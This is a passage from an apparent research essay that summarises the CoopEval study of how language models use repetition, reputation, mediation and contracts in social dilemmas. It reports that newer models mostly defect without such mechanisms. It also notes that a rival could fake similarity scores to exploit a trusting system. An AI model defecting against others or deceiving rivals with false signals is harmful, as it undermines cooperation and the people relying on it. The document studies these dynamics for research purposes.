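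None of this tests whether a system would correct its own attitude. Another commenter on the experiment suggested telling the trained model how its training had changed it and seeing whether it moved back, which would be closer to such a test.

### Which cooperation mechanisms current models can use

Remedies such as simulated conflict require systems to recognise a useful arrangement and use it properly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well language models do this, using simpler arrangements. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models were told to maximise their own points in four games where each side gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. The researchers collected more than 50,000 decisions, with three repetitions of each combination.

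Without any help, the newer models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

- Repetition let the same players meet again, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time.
- Reputation gave each player a new partner every round and showed it the partner's recent record. A second version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
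- Mediation let players hand their decision to a mediator, which chose for them according to who else had done so.
- Contracts let players agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

In the last two, the models proposed mediators or contracts themselves and voted on which to use. A good contract can be simple. In the experiment's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets nothing. If a contract makes a lone defector give its partner 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the partner with 2. Each player then earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. A mediator can have much the same effect by cooperating when both players delegate to it and defecting when only one does.

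Tewolde and colleagues proved that each mechanism can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. The result requires the fuller record for reputation, and a high enough chance of further rounds where play repeats. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so the proof does not show which equilibrium the players will reach. The table gives average scores, where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 the result if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after a simulation in which users switched to whichever models earned more.

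| Mechanism | Average score | After users switched models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models did poorly with reputation partly because they seemed unable to use a partner's record. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record yet, and more information made things worse. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts and mediation may be easier because they make the altered incentives explicit, while reputation requires a model to interpret a history. He cautions that other versions of these mechanisms could change the ranking, since the study compared only one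 or two of each.

Without repetition, mediation or contracts, competition between models eliminated the one model that sometimes cooperated. With any of these mechanisms, it favoured models that cooperated reliably. This gives some support to the argument that selection removes habits that lower an agent's payoff, but only where the rules already make those habits lower it.

The two best mechanisms, contracts and mediators, also rely on a trusted enforcer, which A and B may not have. The program running the experiment enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's published plan. Two powerful systems would have to build an enforcer that both trusted. Repetition needs no enforcer, but it cannot deter a system that expects to destroy its rival in the first round.

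Most of the games also did not involve a dispute over shares, since full cooperation was an obvious target. Contracts brought some of that dispute back. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in these games, although the problem mostly disappeared once users' switching had reduced the share of models that defected.

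Mechanisms can also lead models to cooperate for poor reasons. Tewolde reports that in the similarity experiments by Kundu and colleagues, arbitrary similarity scores had about the same effect as scores from meaningful tests, and that models tended to overestimate how similar they were to others. A rival could fake such a score to exploit a system that trusted it.

CoopEval did not include simulated conflict or surrogate goals. Researchers could have language models play the 50-or-60 game twice, once where a clash leads to a destructive fight and once where the models can choose to simulate the fight instead. They could then record how many pairs chose the simulation, whether models demanded more when it was available, and what happened when a model that had counted on it met a rival that refused.
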